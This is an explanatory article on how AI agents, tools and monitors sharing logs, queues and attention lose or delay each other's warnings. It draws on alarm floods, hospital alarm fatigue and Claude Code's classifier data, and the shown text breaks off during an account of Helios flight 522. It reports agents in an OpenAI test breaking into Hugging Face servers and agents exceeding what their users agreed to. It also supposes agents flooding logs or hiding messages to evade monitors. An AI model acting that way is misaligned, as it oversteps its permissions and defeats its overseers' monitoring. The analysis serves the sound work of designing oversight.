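# Interference among AI agents, tools and monitors that share channels, logs or signals

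## What counts as interference between agents, tools and monitors

Interference among AI agents, tools and monitors is the loss or delay of one component's warning because another component is present. It can happen even when neither component is hostile or broken, as long as they share a channel. A shared channel is any medium that several components write to or read from, such as a message queue, a log, a network connection, an alarm sound, or the attention of the person who reads the warnings. A warning is a signal meant to make a person or a program act on a problem, and a monitor is any program, AI model or person that watches a system and issues warnings.

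Few studies have directly examined interference in AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) points out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although those systems will soon interact, and that most of the dynamics it describes have not yet emerged. Much of the evidence therefore comes from process plants, aviation, medicine, spacecraft and cloud computing, where people have dealt with crowded alarms for decades.

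### One warning and its seven stages

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a software system that uses a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) to plan and carry out self-directed actions towards goals that people have set. Tools are the programs an agent operates, such as a file editor or a test runner. Gradient Institute observes that little stops an organisation with one agent from having many, and that these agents will interact either on instruction or incidentally, because they work on separate tasks in the same environment. Incidental interactions are harder to warn about because nobody plans for them.

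In a hypothetical small company, three coding agents work on the online shop. One writes new features, one repairs failing tests, and one updates the outside software libraries the shop depends on. Two monitors watch them. The scanner is a simple program that searches every changed file for passwords. The model monitor is a language model that reads the agents' commands and flags any that stray from the assigned work. All five write to one log. The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines a log as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets. A sorting program moves some log entries into a review queue, a list of warnings that one engineer works through. At 17:00 the company publishes whatever code is ready.

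At 14:05 the feature agent copies the password of the customer database into a file due for release.

| Stage | What happens to the password warning | How another component could stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The scanner finds the password in the file | The test agent locks the file, and the scanner cannot open it |
| Sending | The scanner composes an entry for the log | The model monitor, on the same machine, takes the memory the scanner needs |
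| Transport | The network carries the entry to the log server | The library agent's downloads fill the connection |
| Storage | The server saves the entry | The test agent's output fills the disk, and the server deletes old entries |
| Selection | The sorting program gives the entry a place in the queue | The sorting program merges it with an entry that looks similar |
| Reading | The engineer opens the item and understands it | Items from other components stand ahead of it |
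| Action | The engineer halts the release and changes the password | The test agent has control of the release system, and the engineer has to wait |

The path can also be divided in other ways. NIST lists generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of log data, and a warning can also be lost at disposal. *AlertGuardian* (2026), a paper on alerts in large cloud systems, describes a cycle in which engineers write a rule, the rule fires, staff handle the alert, and what they learn feeds back into the rule. How staff handle alerts therefore affects which alerts fire later.

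The reader can also be an AI agent. *Agentic Observability* (2026) presents a setup for Adobe's online-commerce systems in which the monitoring system sends each alert to a language-model agent, which extracts the name of the affected service and fetches the relevant logs. Two other agents help diagnose the problem, and people confirm the riskier repairs.

### With the component and without it

A component interferes with a warning if the warning does not lead to timely action but would have done so without the component. Philosophers and courts apply the same kind of test to causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) credits its best-known modern form to David Lewis, for whom a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) calls it the "but-for"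 test, because the effect would not have occurred but for the cause. Safety engineers use a related term, "freedom from interference", for the absence of such effects between parts of a machine.

The useful comparison "without B" keeps the problem as it was, with the password in the file at 14:05 and the release at 17:00, and removes only what B did to the warning on its path. B still does its work, but on its own log, connection and machine. If the company had never installed B, the code would have been different and might not have contained the password. Lewis restricted his theory in a similar way, so that the past normally stays as it was until about the moment of the imagined change.

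Whether a warning is timely depends on what its reader can still do. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied alarms for simulated robot arms controlled by AI models. The researchers saved the state of the robot and model at intervals, then restored it and tried different responses from there, 128,340 times in all. They defined the deadline as the last saved moment at which some available response still succeeds with a chosen probability, one half in the main analysis. In one failed attempt, that moment was step 48, and at step 56 the attempt no longer met the criterion. Among 66 failures of one model on a harder set of tasks, 14 contained a recoverable moment if the robot could only carry on, and 34 did if it could also perform a scripted recovery. Similarly, an engineer who can withdraw a release after publication has more time to deal with most faults, but not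 with a leaked password, which a stranger may already have copied.

Some organisations have rules that set the deadline. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and that work will pause automatically if an issue is not resolved.

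### Neighbouring failures

Many problems go unheeded for reasons other than interference. The clearest case is a missed detection, where there would have been no warning even without interference. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes three groups of customer-service agents, each with its own monitor. One group escalates 13 per cent of its cases (usually 12), another escalates 19 per cent (usually 18), and the third needs a manager's approval for 24 per cent (usually 25), so no monitor raises a warning. But the groups are passing the same problems around in a circle, with five agent contacts per problem where one or two should be enough. If any one monitor were removed, the other two would still register normal figures, so they are not interfering with one another. The solution is to correlate the three sets of figures, and separating the monitors further would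 make the problem worse.

Honest disagreement is harder to distinguish from interference. On 27 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. That was a bad decision in hindsight, but nothing in Axios' account suggests that another component kept the alert from them.

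Monitors can also disagree. Suppose the model monitor reports that the string in the file is a dummy password for testing, and the engineer believes it. Without that report, the engineer would have halted the release, so the model monitor interfered if the only test is whether its report changed the outcome. But the engineer's job is to weigh evidence, and here there were two pieces of evidence about the same problem. An effect that comes only through evidence about the problem should not count as interference, even if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

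That exclusion leaves some cases hard to classify. Gradient Institute describes an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a contact list, and another created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The rest took the file as proof that the list had existed and been corrupted, and they devoted all their efforts to recovering it, although people repeatedly told them that there had never been a list. The agents made an honest error if they weighed those corrections against the file and still believed the file, but it was interference if the recovery work kept them from considering the corrections. The account fits both explanations, and only a rerun without the file's effects could begin to distinguish them.

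Interference here means a side effect of components doing their ordinary work. This excludes deliberate evasion, although evasion can also pass the comparison. An agent might write junk to the log to bury a warning, or hide messages to other agents in innocent-looking text so that no warning arises. The distinction matters in practice because giving a noisy test agent its own log solves the problem, whereas an agent intent on evasion will try another route.

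### Three hard cases

Suppose both monitors find the password, and the sorting program drops the later entry as a duplicate. The engineer never sees the model monitor's warning, which would have arrived without the sorting program, but halts the release anyway because of the scanner's warning. The comparison should be based on whether the problem was handled, not whether each message arrived. Someone dealt with the password in time, so the sorting program did no harm. This reasoning holds only if the filter identifies duplicates correctly. *AlertGuardian* gives an example in which a single rule for high processor use fires for pod-1 and again for pod-2 (a pod is a small group of programs that a cloud system runs as a unit), and the two alerts are for distinct events. A filter that compared only the names of rules would merge them, and if pod-2 then went unattended, the filter would have interfered.

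Suppose instead that the test agent finds the password at 14:30, deletes it from the file and sets a new one on the database. At 15:00 the engineer opens the warning, finds nothing left to do and closes it. Under the bare comparison, the test agent interfered, even though it did the engineer's job. Philosophers call this pattern preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an assassin who holds his fire when he sees his partner pull the trigger. Following the problem resolves this case too, provided that the repair was real. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that one may regard a possible cause as preempted only on independent evidence. This is a good rule for warnings, because a closed item in the queue is poor evidence of a repair. The test agent may have deleted the password from the file but left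 it valid, in which case the scanner stops reporting it but anyone who saw the earlier version can still open the database.

The definition fails in the last case. The engineer can open sixty items before 17:00, and the test agent and the model monitor have each put eighty items ahead of the password warning. This is flooding, where more warnings arrive than the reader can examine. Removing either component's items would still leave eighty, which is too many. By the bare comparison, then, neither component interferes, even though together they kept the engineer from reaching the warning.

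Halpern illustrates the same structure with a forest fire that either an arsonist's match or a bolt of lightning would have been enough to start. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains that the forest burns if either one is absent, but not if both are absent. The older definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which that paper uses, counts each as a cause because it allows us to imagine the other away. Halpern's modified definition is stricter because, when testing one factor, it allows us to hold others at their actual values but not to change them. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) concludes that under this version neither the match nor the lightning is a cause, but the pair is. A further clause requires the set to be minimal. Without it, in Halpern's example, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

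For warnings, blaming the pair is better because the operator then knows how much has to change. An operator who blamed only the test agent might move it to a separate queue, and the password warning would still go unread.

The repaired definition starts from a real problem that nobody deals with in time. A set of components S interferes with a warning about that problem if, with the problem held fixed and S's effects on the warning's path removed, the warning leads someone to deal with it in time, and no smaller set drawn from S would be enough. In symbols, let T(S) be 1 if the problem gets a timely response once S's effects are gone, and 0 if it does not. Then S interferes when

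T(∅) = 0, T(S) = 1, and T(R) = 0 for every smaller set R within S,

where the response in the comparison has to come from the warning, and effects through honest evidence stay in place. Several sets can qualify at once. If three components put forty items each ahead of the warning, removing one leaves eighty and removing any two leaves forty. All three pairs then interfere, and the search for a single culprit is pointless.

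T is rarely exactly 0 or 1, because language models and tired engineers don't always behave the same way. Lewis's version for chance events requires that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. By analogy, removing S must raise the chance of timely action by some margin, which the tester should set beforehand. Estimating that chance takes repeated runs from the same starting point. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used four runs from each saved state and sixteen where the result was close. They varied the response to the alarm, but the same design would also work for varying which components are present.

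The number of sets grows fast as components are added. Without the feature agent and the scanner, the shop's other three agents and monitors form seven sets; twenty components form more than a million. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* suggests that not all of these need checking. Its studies of software failures found that one or two factors caused most failures and that nearly all involved six at most. Twenty components form only 210 sets of one or two, and 60,459 sets of up to six. But the NIST finding concerns parameter values in software, and a crowded queue may well be an exception. If ten agents put twenty items each ahead of the password warning, eight of the agents have to be removed before the engineer reaches it. In such cases it makes more sense to vary the load than to list the sets.

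### The argument that one more monitor cannot hurt

Suppose the company considers adding a third monitor. The argument that this can never make the shop less safe, because at worst the new monitor finds nothing, depends on five premises about that monitor.

1. It catches some events that the others miss.
2. It does not change what the others measure or how their signals appear. (A warning that arrives but cannot be told apart from other signals is masked.)
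3. It does not slow the delivery of their warnings.
4. It does not use up the reader's attention.
5. It does not lead anyone to switch off or discount other warnings.

If premises 2 to 5 hold, every warning that used to lead to action still does, so the set of problems that get a response cannot shrink. Premise 1 adds that the set grows. If only premise 1 is false, the company has wasted its money but is otherwise no worse off, whereas if any of the others is false, some problems that used to get a response may no longer get one.

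The gain from a new monitor can turn into a loss. Suppose the old monitors raise ten real warnings a week and the engineer reads them all. The new monitor adds five real warnings and hundreds of false ones, and the engineer now reads only three in five warnings, in no particular order. On average, the engineer sees nine of the fifteen real warnings, so the company fixes one fewer problem each week even though it detects five more. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes this pressure in agent systems, where analysts give as much attention to a trivial anomaly as to a critical failure if nobody ranks the findings.

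Concerns that adding safeguards can backfire predate AI agents. After the attacks of September 2001, Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra security forces at American nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) lists Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Common-mode error, where one fault defeats several safeguards at once, threatens premise 2 if the added safeguard introduces the fault. Social shirking, where each guard relies on the others, is close to premise 5. Overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take larger risks, falls outside all five premises because the number of problems can rise even if every warning gets through. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a generic security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of the three hypotheses. This makes the mechanisms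 plausible but doesn't show how common they are at real sites.

The premises also leave out false alarms that people act on. In the robot experiments of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, one response to an alarm was to stop the attempt and start again. Even with an ideal detector, which recognised every failure at once, the needless restarts outweighed the savings from early stops once false alarms interrupted more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded. So the five premises show only that no old warning is wasted, which is a narrower claim than the slogan. Whether the shop is safer also depends on how much harm the new monitor's mistakes do and on how much more risk people take because it is there.

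Even the narrower claim needs premises 2 to 5 to hold in practice. The following sections test the premises, beginning with the reader's attention.

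## Too many alerts for the people or models that read them

More reading time solves flooding but not masking. In the online shop's flooded queue, the engineer would understand the password warning at once but has no time to reach it. If the warning were masked, the engineer would miss it even with the whole afternoon to read, because it would look like the routine entries around it.

A backlog of alerts can last much longer than the failure that caused it. Suppose an engineer reads 20 items an hour and 15 arrive in a normal hour. An outside service fails for ten minutes, and every agent that depends on it reports errors, adding 100 items to the queue. The engineer can clear only five extra items an hour, so the backlog lasts 20 working hours. In general, a burst of N extra items takes N/(μ − λ) hours to clear, where μ is the hourly reading rate and λ is the normal hourly arrival rate. The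 same burst therefore causes a longer backlog when the reader has less spare capacity. If 19 items arrived in a normal hour, the 100 extra items would take 100 working hours to clear.

### Alarm floods in control rooms

Process plants have long dealt with such bursts, because one upset can push many measurements past their limits at once. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire that shut one of them down. About five hours later, another part of the site exploded. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose only other outlet was the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where the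 plant burns off waste gas. The flare system could not handle the liquid. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire from a source about 110 metres away.

HSE lists the excessive number of alarms among the failures because it made the operators' response less effective. In its guidance on alarm management, HSE says the staff faced a barrage of alarms for the whole five hours. But in the summary, HSE also blames poor maintenance, an unassessed plant modification, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With so many causes, fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion. The false valve reading would have misled the operators even if no alarms had sounded. The flood of alarms probably left them too little time to work out from other instruments that liquid was going into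 the vessel and not coming out.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission that investigated it thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation but found it seriously deficient in an accident, because no system suppressed the unimportant signals. Some key indicators were also placed where the operators could not see them, and fewer alarms would not have fixed this. A company that tests its agent monitors in a quiet week can run into the same problem, because a queue of alerts that looks manageable then may be too long to handle when many agents fail at once.

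IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms come faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The lower threshold for the end means that a rate hovering around ten isn't counted as many short floods. IChemE drew its definitions from the American standard ISA-18.2 and from the guidance of EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment.

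The definition rests on a judgement of what one person can handle. Ten alarms in ten minutes leaves the operator one minute for each. HSE's guidance requires every alarm to have a defined response, and the operator to have enough time to carry it out before conditions at the plant get worse, so that minute has to cover noticing, diagnosing and acting.

People can sort alarms much faster than that if sorting is all they do. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues asked 45 volunteers to mark each alarm message in a scrolling list as a target or a non-target, and to compare pairs of rotated figures in spare moments. Messages came every one, four or eight seconds, and 2, 6 or 10 per cent of them were targets. Volunteers detected targets about equally well at four and eight seconds, but less well at one. The share of targets made no significant difference.

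That last result is uncertain because each of the nine groups had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even the list with the least noise was nine-tenths noise, and the volunteers had no plant to run. Stanton and colleagues doubted that anyone could set a single best rate, because so much depends on the information, the context, and the operator's skill and other duties. A company that monitors AI agents would do better to calculate a limit from its own response times. If checking an alert means reading back through an agent's commands and takes nearly ten minutes, one person can handle about 50 in an eight-hour day.

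Average alarm rates can also make a system look better or worse than it is. Sixty alarms in an hour may mean one alarm every minute, or a faulty sensor that fired sixty times in one minute and then stayed silent. In a dissertation on alarm floods, Hills compared companies' alarm records with ISA-18.2, EEMUA's guide and the international standard IEC 62682, and found that alarms firing at high frequency corrupted the performance measurements.

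Reducing the number of alarms does not guarantee a better response. Stanton and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita, who compared a conventional display with one that used logical rules to remove 80 per cent of the alarms and coded the alarm information by colour. With the advanced display, operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. Sanquist and Fujita thought this might reflect more effective diagnosis. Stanton and colleagues suspected that some of the missing alarms had been useful, since operators also rely on alarms to follow what the plant is doing.

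### Fifty places in a review queue

Suppose a company's reviewers can read 50 alerts a day about its AI agents. Monitor A sends 20 alerts a day, of which 10 are real, and the reviewers read them all. The company then adds monitor B, which sends 480 alerts a day, of which 12 are real. B finds more real problems than A, and the queue now holds 22 real warnings among 500 alerts. If the reviewers pick 50 at random, they can expect to see 50 × 22/500 = 2.2 real warnings a day instead of 10, and on about one day in eleven they will see none.

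The loss disappears if the company reserves 20 of the 50 places for A. The reviewers then read everything from A and 30 alerts from B, which contain 30 × 12/480 = 0.75 real warnings on average.

| Arrangement | Real warnings seen from A | Real warnings seen from B | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A and B, 50 alerts at random | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 places for A, 30 for B | 10 | 0.75 | 10.75 |

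Half of A's alerts are real warnings, compared with one in forty of B's. Choosing alerts at random gives B 48 of the 50 places. To match the 10 real warnings that A delivered alone, at least one in five alerts in a mixed queue would have to be real. B could meet that condition with the same 12 real warnings if it sent no more than 90 alerts a day.

Reading the oldest alerts first does more damage over time than choosing at random, though it may seem fairer. The reviewers fall behind by 450 alerts every day, and on day 100 they are reading alerts from day 10. By then nobody can halt a release or revoke a password in time.

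Reserving places is a simple priority rule that depends on the company having judged the monitors correctly. The sums above treat all real warnings as equally serious. If A watches for broken tests and B for leaks of customer data, one real warning from B could easily matter more than twenty from A. Twenty is the break-even point, where a place is worth the same whichever monitor gets it. Reserved places also go unused when A has too few alerts to fill them, unless the system gives them to B.

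Reading some of B's alerts gives the company 0.75 real warnings a day and also lets it learn whether B has improved. In 20 working days the reviewers read 600 of B's alerts and should find about 15 real ones, give or take four by chance. That sample is large enough to show that B is far less accurate than A, but too small to detect a rise from 2.5 to 3 per cent in the share of B's alerts that are real.

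### Readers who expect a false alarm

The queue example assumes that reviewers always read 50 alerts, and read the fiftieth as carefully as the first. Hospital experience makes that doubtful. Drew, Harris and colleagues spent 31 days recording every alarm from the bedside monitors of five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, including silent text messages. Of these, 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

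Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8 per cent were false. They compared all seven available traces of the heart's electrical activity with blood pressure, oxygen readings and medical records, and agreed with one another 95 per cent of the time. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. The false-alarm rate may not hold for the other two million or so alarms, because the nurses judged only six kinds of rhythm alarm, all of which the hospital thought important enough to sound.

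Each bed sounded an alarm roughly every eight minutes on average, but a nurse hears more than one bed. At that rate, the 16-bed cardiac unit would produce about 21 audible alarms in ten minutes, twice the threshold for an alarm flood in a process plant. The hospital had caused some of the noise by changing the alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, from the manufacturer's setting of silent text to a beep. Patients whose atrial fibrillation persisted then set it off repeatedly.

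The monitors also sent 791,632 technical alarms, such as warnings of a noisy signal. If the noise continues, the monitor stops checking for abnormal rhythms, even lethal ones, and sends another technical alarm to report this. The equivalent in a review queue for AI agents would be a notice that a monitor has stopped running, listed among hundreds of warnings about slow connections. That notice should have a reserved place in the queue even though it reports no misbehaviour.

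Drew and colleagues measured the alarms but not how nurses responded to them. As an example of the consequences, they cite a death that the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, the loss of sensitivity that comes with constant alarms, had contributed. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports a similar burden elsewhere, with as many as 85 to 99 per cent of intensive-care alarms being false or clinically insignificant. It adds that the overload may lead nurses to respond late or not at all. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses sometimes turn alarms off when they should not. Together, these sources make a strong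 case that the overload exists and a plausible one that it harms patients, but they do not show how much each extra false alarm reduces nurses' attention.

People probably learn to dismiss alarms from experience. Stanton and colleagues cite Hale and Glendon's proposal that after enough false alarms, a person's first hypothesis about the next one is that it is false too. At the rate in San Francisco, a nurse who assumed this about a rhythm alarm would be right almost nine times in ten. Each correct dismissal strengthens the habit, and the person gets no warning that the next alarm is real.

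### Permission prompts from coding agents

Software developers who work with AI agents are now in a similar position. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before running a command, and each request is a small warning that something might go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

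A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading, because a perfectly careful user will approve 99 per cent of prompts if one in a hundred is dangerous. Anthropic notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, but they may reject a plan for many reasons other than danger. Measuring users' attention requires knowing which prompts they should have refused.

Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

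The testers were working in a practice environment on code that was not theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. The 13.6 per cent figure may well be too low for developers on their own projects. Low stakes explain less of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, because the stakes were low from the start. But testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful to begin with, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall.

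Many users have gone further and turned prompts off, which removes their protection no matter how carefully the user would have read them. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had at some time used the mode that skips permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. It also found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permissions.

### Bug reports written with AI

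Maintainers of free software receive too many reports from people outside their projects. Daniel Stenberg created curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and his project used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. As AI tools made reports easy to write, the project received many that described no real flaw. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people who had used it, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project ended its payments in January 2026. Submitters had also started labelling every report critical, so the maintainers could not sort reports by claimed severity.

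Automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid, also led Google to pause its reward scheme for open source software, according to a report in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reports that worthless submissions are no longer a problem for curl. Nearly every report now shows signs of AI use, and most are very good. The project confirms 15 to 16 per cent of reports as security flaws, about the same as before the AI wave, and many of the others identify ordinary bugs. But reports arrive at about twice the rate of 2025, which was already more than double that of earlier years. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend.

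At that confirmation rate, maintainers still read six or seven reports for every security flaw, and a confirmed flaw takes more of their time than a worthless report because they have to repair it, announce it and release a new version. Better accuracy is therefore only a partial remedy for flooding. It raises the value of each alert read, but once there are more real warnings than readers can handle, the only options are to find more readers or leave some real problems for later. Delay is also getting riskier, since attackers can run the same tools and find the same flaws before maintainers repair them.

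### Model reviewers do not tire, but they still have limits

A model could read the alerts instead of a person. It does not get bored, and a company can run as many copies as it will pay for. Anthropic's experiment supports the first point. A classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block a command, blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands, and its rate stayed the same however long the session was. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 planted commands it let through, so having the same people check after it would have added very little.

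Even when a model reviews the agents' work, someone has to choose which actions it reads carefully, quickly or not at all, because of cost and delay. Claude Code's automatic mode lets an agent read files and edit those inside the project without consulting the classifier, partly so that routine coding does not have to wait. Other actions go to a fast filter that gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go on to a slower check, in which the model reasons at length before deciding. Anthropic chose this design because reasoning thoroughly about every action would cost too much.

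Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the excessive ones. Adding the slower check cut false blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. The slower check reviews only the actions the filter has blocked, so it can release harmless ones but may also release excessive ones, and it cannot catch any the filter missed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two steps together could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

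In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Attempts to fix this with better instructions did more harm than good. Every copy of the model is likely to go wrong on the same kind of request, unlike a tired person, whose mistakes are scattered.

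A single item can also contain too much for a model to read well. Anthropic's classifier did worse on the set of excessive actions when its input included the agent's own messages and tool outputs as well as the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's own account less likely to influence the decision. The comparison does not show how much each explanation matters, but it is a reason to doubt that a model will cope with an overloaded queue if it is given the whole queue at once.

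If these error rates also held for the review queue, a model may still be worth using to screen monitor B's 480 alerts before the reviewers see them. The fast filter would pass about 11 real warnings and 40 false ones. Only 30 places are left after monitor A's alerts, so the reviewers would see between six and seven of the real ones. The full sequence would pass about 10 real warnings and 2 false ones, which would all fit. The reviewers would then see about 20 of the 22 real warnings each day, compared with 10.75 when they reserved places without any screening. The full sequence misses more real warnings than the fast filter, but it works better here because the reviewers can check everything it passes.

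The real gain would probably be smaller. The rates come from judging an agent's actions, and B's false alerts are cases that one monitor has already misjudged, so they would be harder for a second monitor to judge correctly than ordinary traffic. If B and the screen use the same model, they may also share blind spots.

Even a low rate of false blocks can produce too many alerts when volume is high. If 100,000 harmless actions by a company's agents reach the classifier each day, a rate of 0.4 per cent would produce 400 false blocks, eight times what the reviewers in the example can read. Claude Code avoids much of this by returning each refusal to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. Claude Code goes back to manual approvals after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This approach keeps the user's queue short, but a person may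 never learn of an agent that attempts something dangerous once or twice and then finds another way.

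## Warnings that arrive but cannot be picked out

A monitor can fail to pick out a warning because a stronger signal covers it, because another warning uses the same signal, or because one source distorts the baseline the monitor uses to judge another source.

Sometimes masking destroys the information in a warning, and sometimes the information survives but a particular reader misses it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a bound that separates the two. Suppose half the records a monitor reads contain a problem. Let P₀ be the distribution of records without the problem and P₁ the distribution of records with it. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₀, P₁), is 0 if the two groups of records look exactly alike and 1 if they have nothing in common. No monitor, however capable, can then be right more often than

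½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

At a distance of 0.2, the best possible monitor gives the right verdict only 60 per cent of the time, and at 0 it does no better than chance. A monitor that has reached this limit can improve only if the signal changes. One that falls short of it is failing to use information in its input, so a better reader or better instructions might be enough.

### Alarm sounds that cover one another

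When two sounds play at once, one can keep a listener from hearing the other, which is called simultaneous masking. A tone raises the loudness that other tones need to be heard, especially tones at nearby frequencies. *Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* describes how Roy Patterson drew attention to this problem in hospitals and proposed rules for the timing and frequencies of alarms. Following his work, the early version of IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarms, included a section on alarm design.

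The IEC 60601-1-8 standard was meant to make alarms easier to hear and identify, but its alarms are short melodies made of tones. In *Using Model Checking to Detect Masking in IEC 60601-1-8-compliant Alarm Configurations*, Bolton, Hasanain and colleagues describe these patterns as particularly susceptible to simultaneous masking.

Testing alarms two at a time can miss interference that occurs only when three sound together. Suppose an oxygen alarm plays a note at 60 decibels. A ventilator alarm and an infusion pump alarm, each sounding alone, would raise the level needed to hear that note to 58 decibels, so a nurse can hear the oxygen alarm over either one. If the two effects add up as sound power does, together they raise the level to 61 decibels, and the nurse can no longer hear the note. Silencing either of the other alarms would make it audible again, so each interferes with the oxygen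 alarm only when the other is also sounding.

Masking also depends on timing, because an alarm's melody has pauses in which another alarm may be audible. If each later alarm can start at any of 100 moments relative to the first, three alarms can overlap in 10,000 ways and five alarms in 100 million. Hasanain, Boyd and Bolton point out in *Using Model Checking to Detect Simultaneous Masking in Medical Alarms* that masking may occur only in very specific or rare situations, which experiments with listeners are likely to miss.

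Their alternative is model checking, an automated way to prove properties of systems in which several processes run at once. The researchers describe each alarm as a sequence of pauses and notes of set frequency and volume, and add formulas from hearing research for how much one tone masks another. A program then searches the possible combinations for one in which an alarm cannot be heard. If it finds none, the alarms do not make one another inaudible in any situation the model covers.

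However, the model may not include every sound in the room. *Re-Sounding Alarms*, a review of alarm design, cites studies of operating theatres and intensive-care units in which telephones masked urgent alarms. A proof about six alarms does not apply if the room also has a telephone that the model omits.

In the online shop, the scanner's entry about the password stays in the log word for word, whatever the test agent writes around it, whereas a loud sound can drown out a quiet one. A warning in a log can be drowned out, however, when a monitor reads a total instead of the entries. Suppose the shop's agents together log about 10,000 errors an hour, typically varying by 100 either way. One day the feature agent's errors rise from 10 an hour to 40. The total rises by 30, well within its usual variation. If the total follows a bell curve and normal and abnormal hours are equally likely, a monitor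 that reads only the total can classify an hour correctly at most 56 per cent of the time. A monitor that counts the feature agent's errors separately would detect a fourfold rise.

### One horn for two warnings on Helios flight 522

Until design changes in the 2000s and later, the Boeing 737 used one horn for two warnings. According to the pilots' website Code7700, the horn meant on the ground that the aircraft was not correctly set up for take-off. In the air, it meant that the cabin altitude was too high, so the air in the cabin was dangerously thin.

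On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios left Larnaca for Prague, via Athens, with 121 people on board. The cabin pressure switch was set to manual, according to *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006) by AAIASB, the Greek board that investigated the crash. An engineer had checked the cabin for leaks a few hours earlier, and the board thought that someone's failure to return the switch to automatic afterwards could have contributed to the crash. The pilots then missed the switch's position in one procedure and two checklists.

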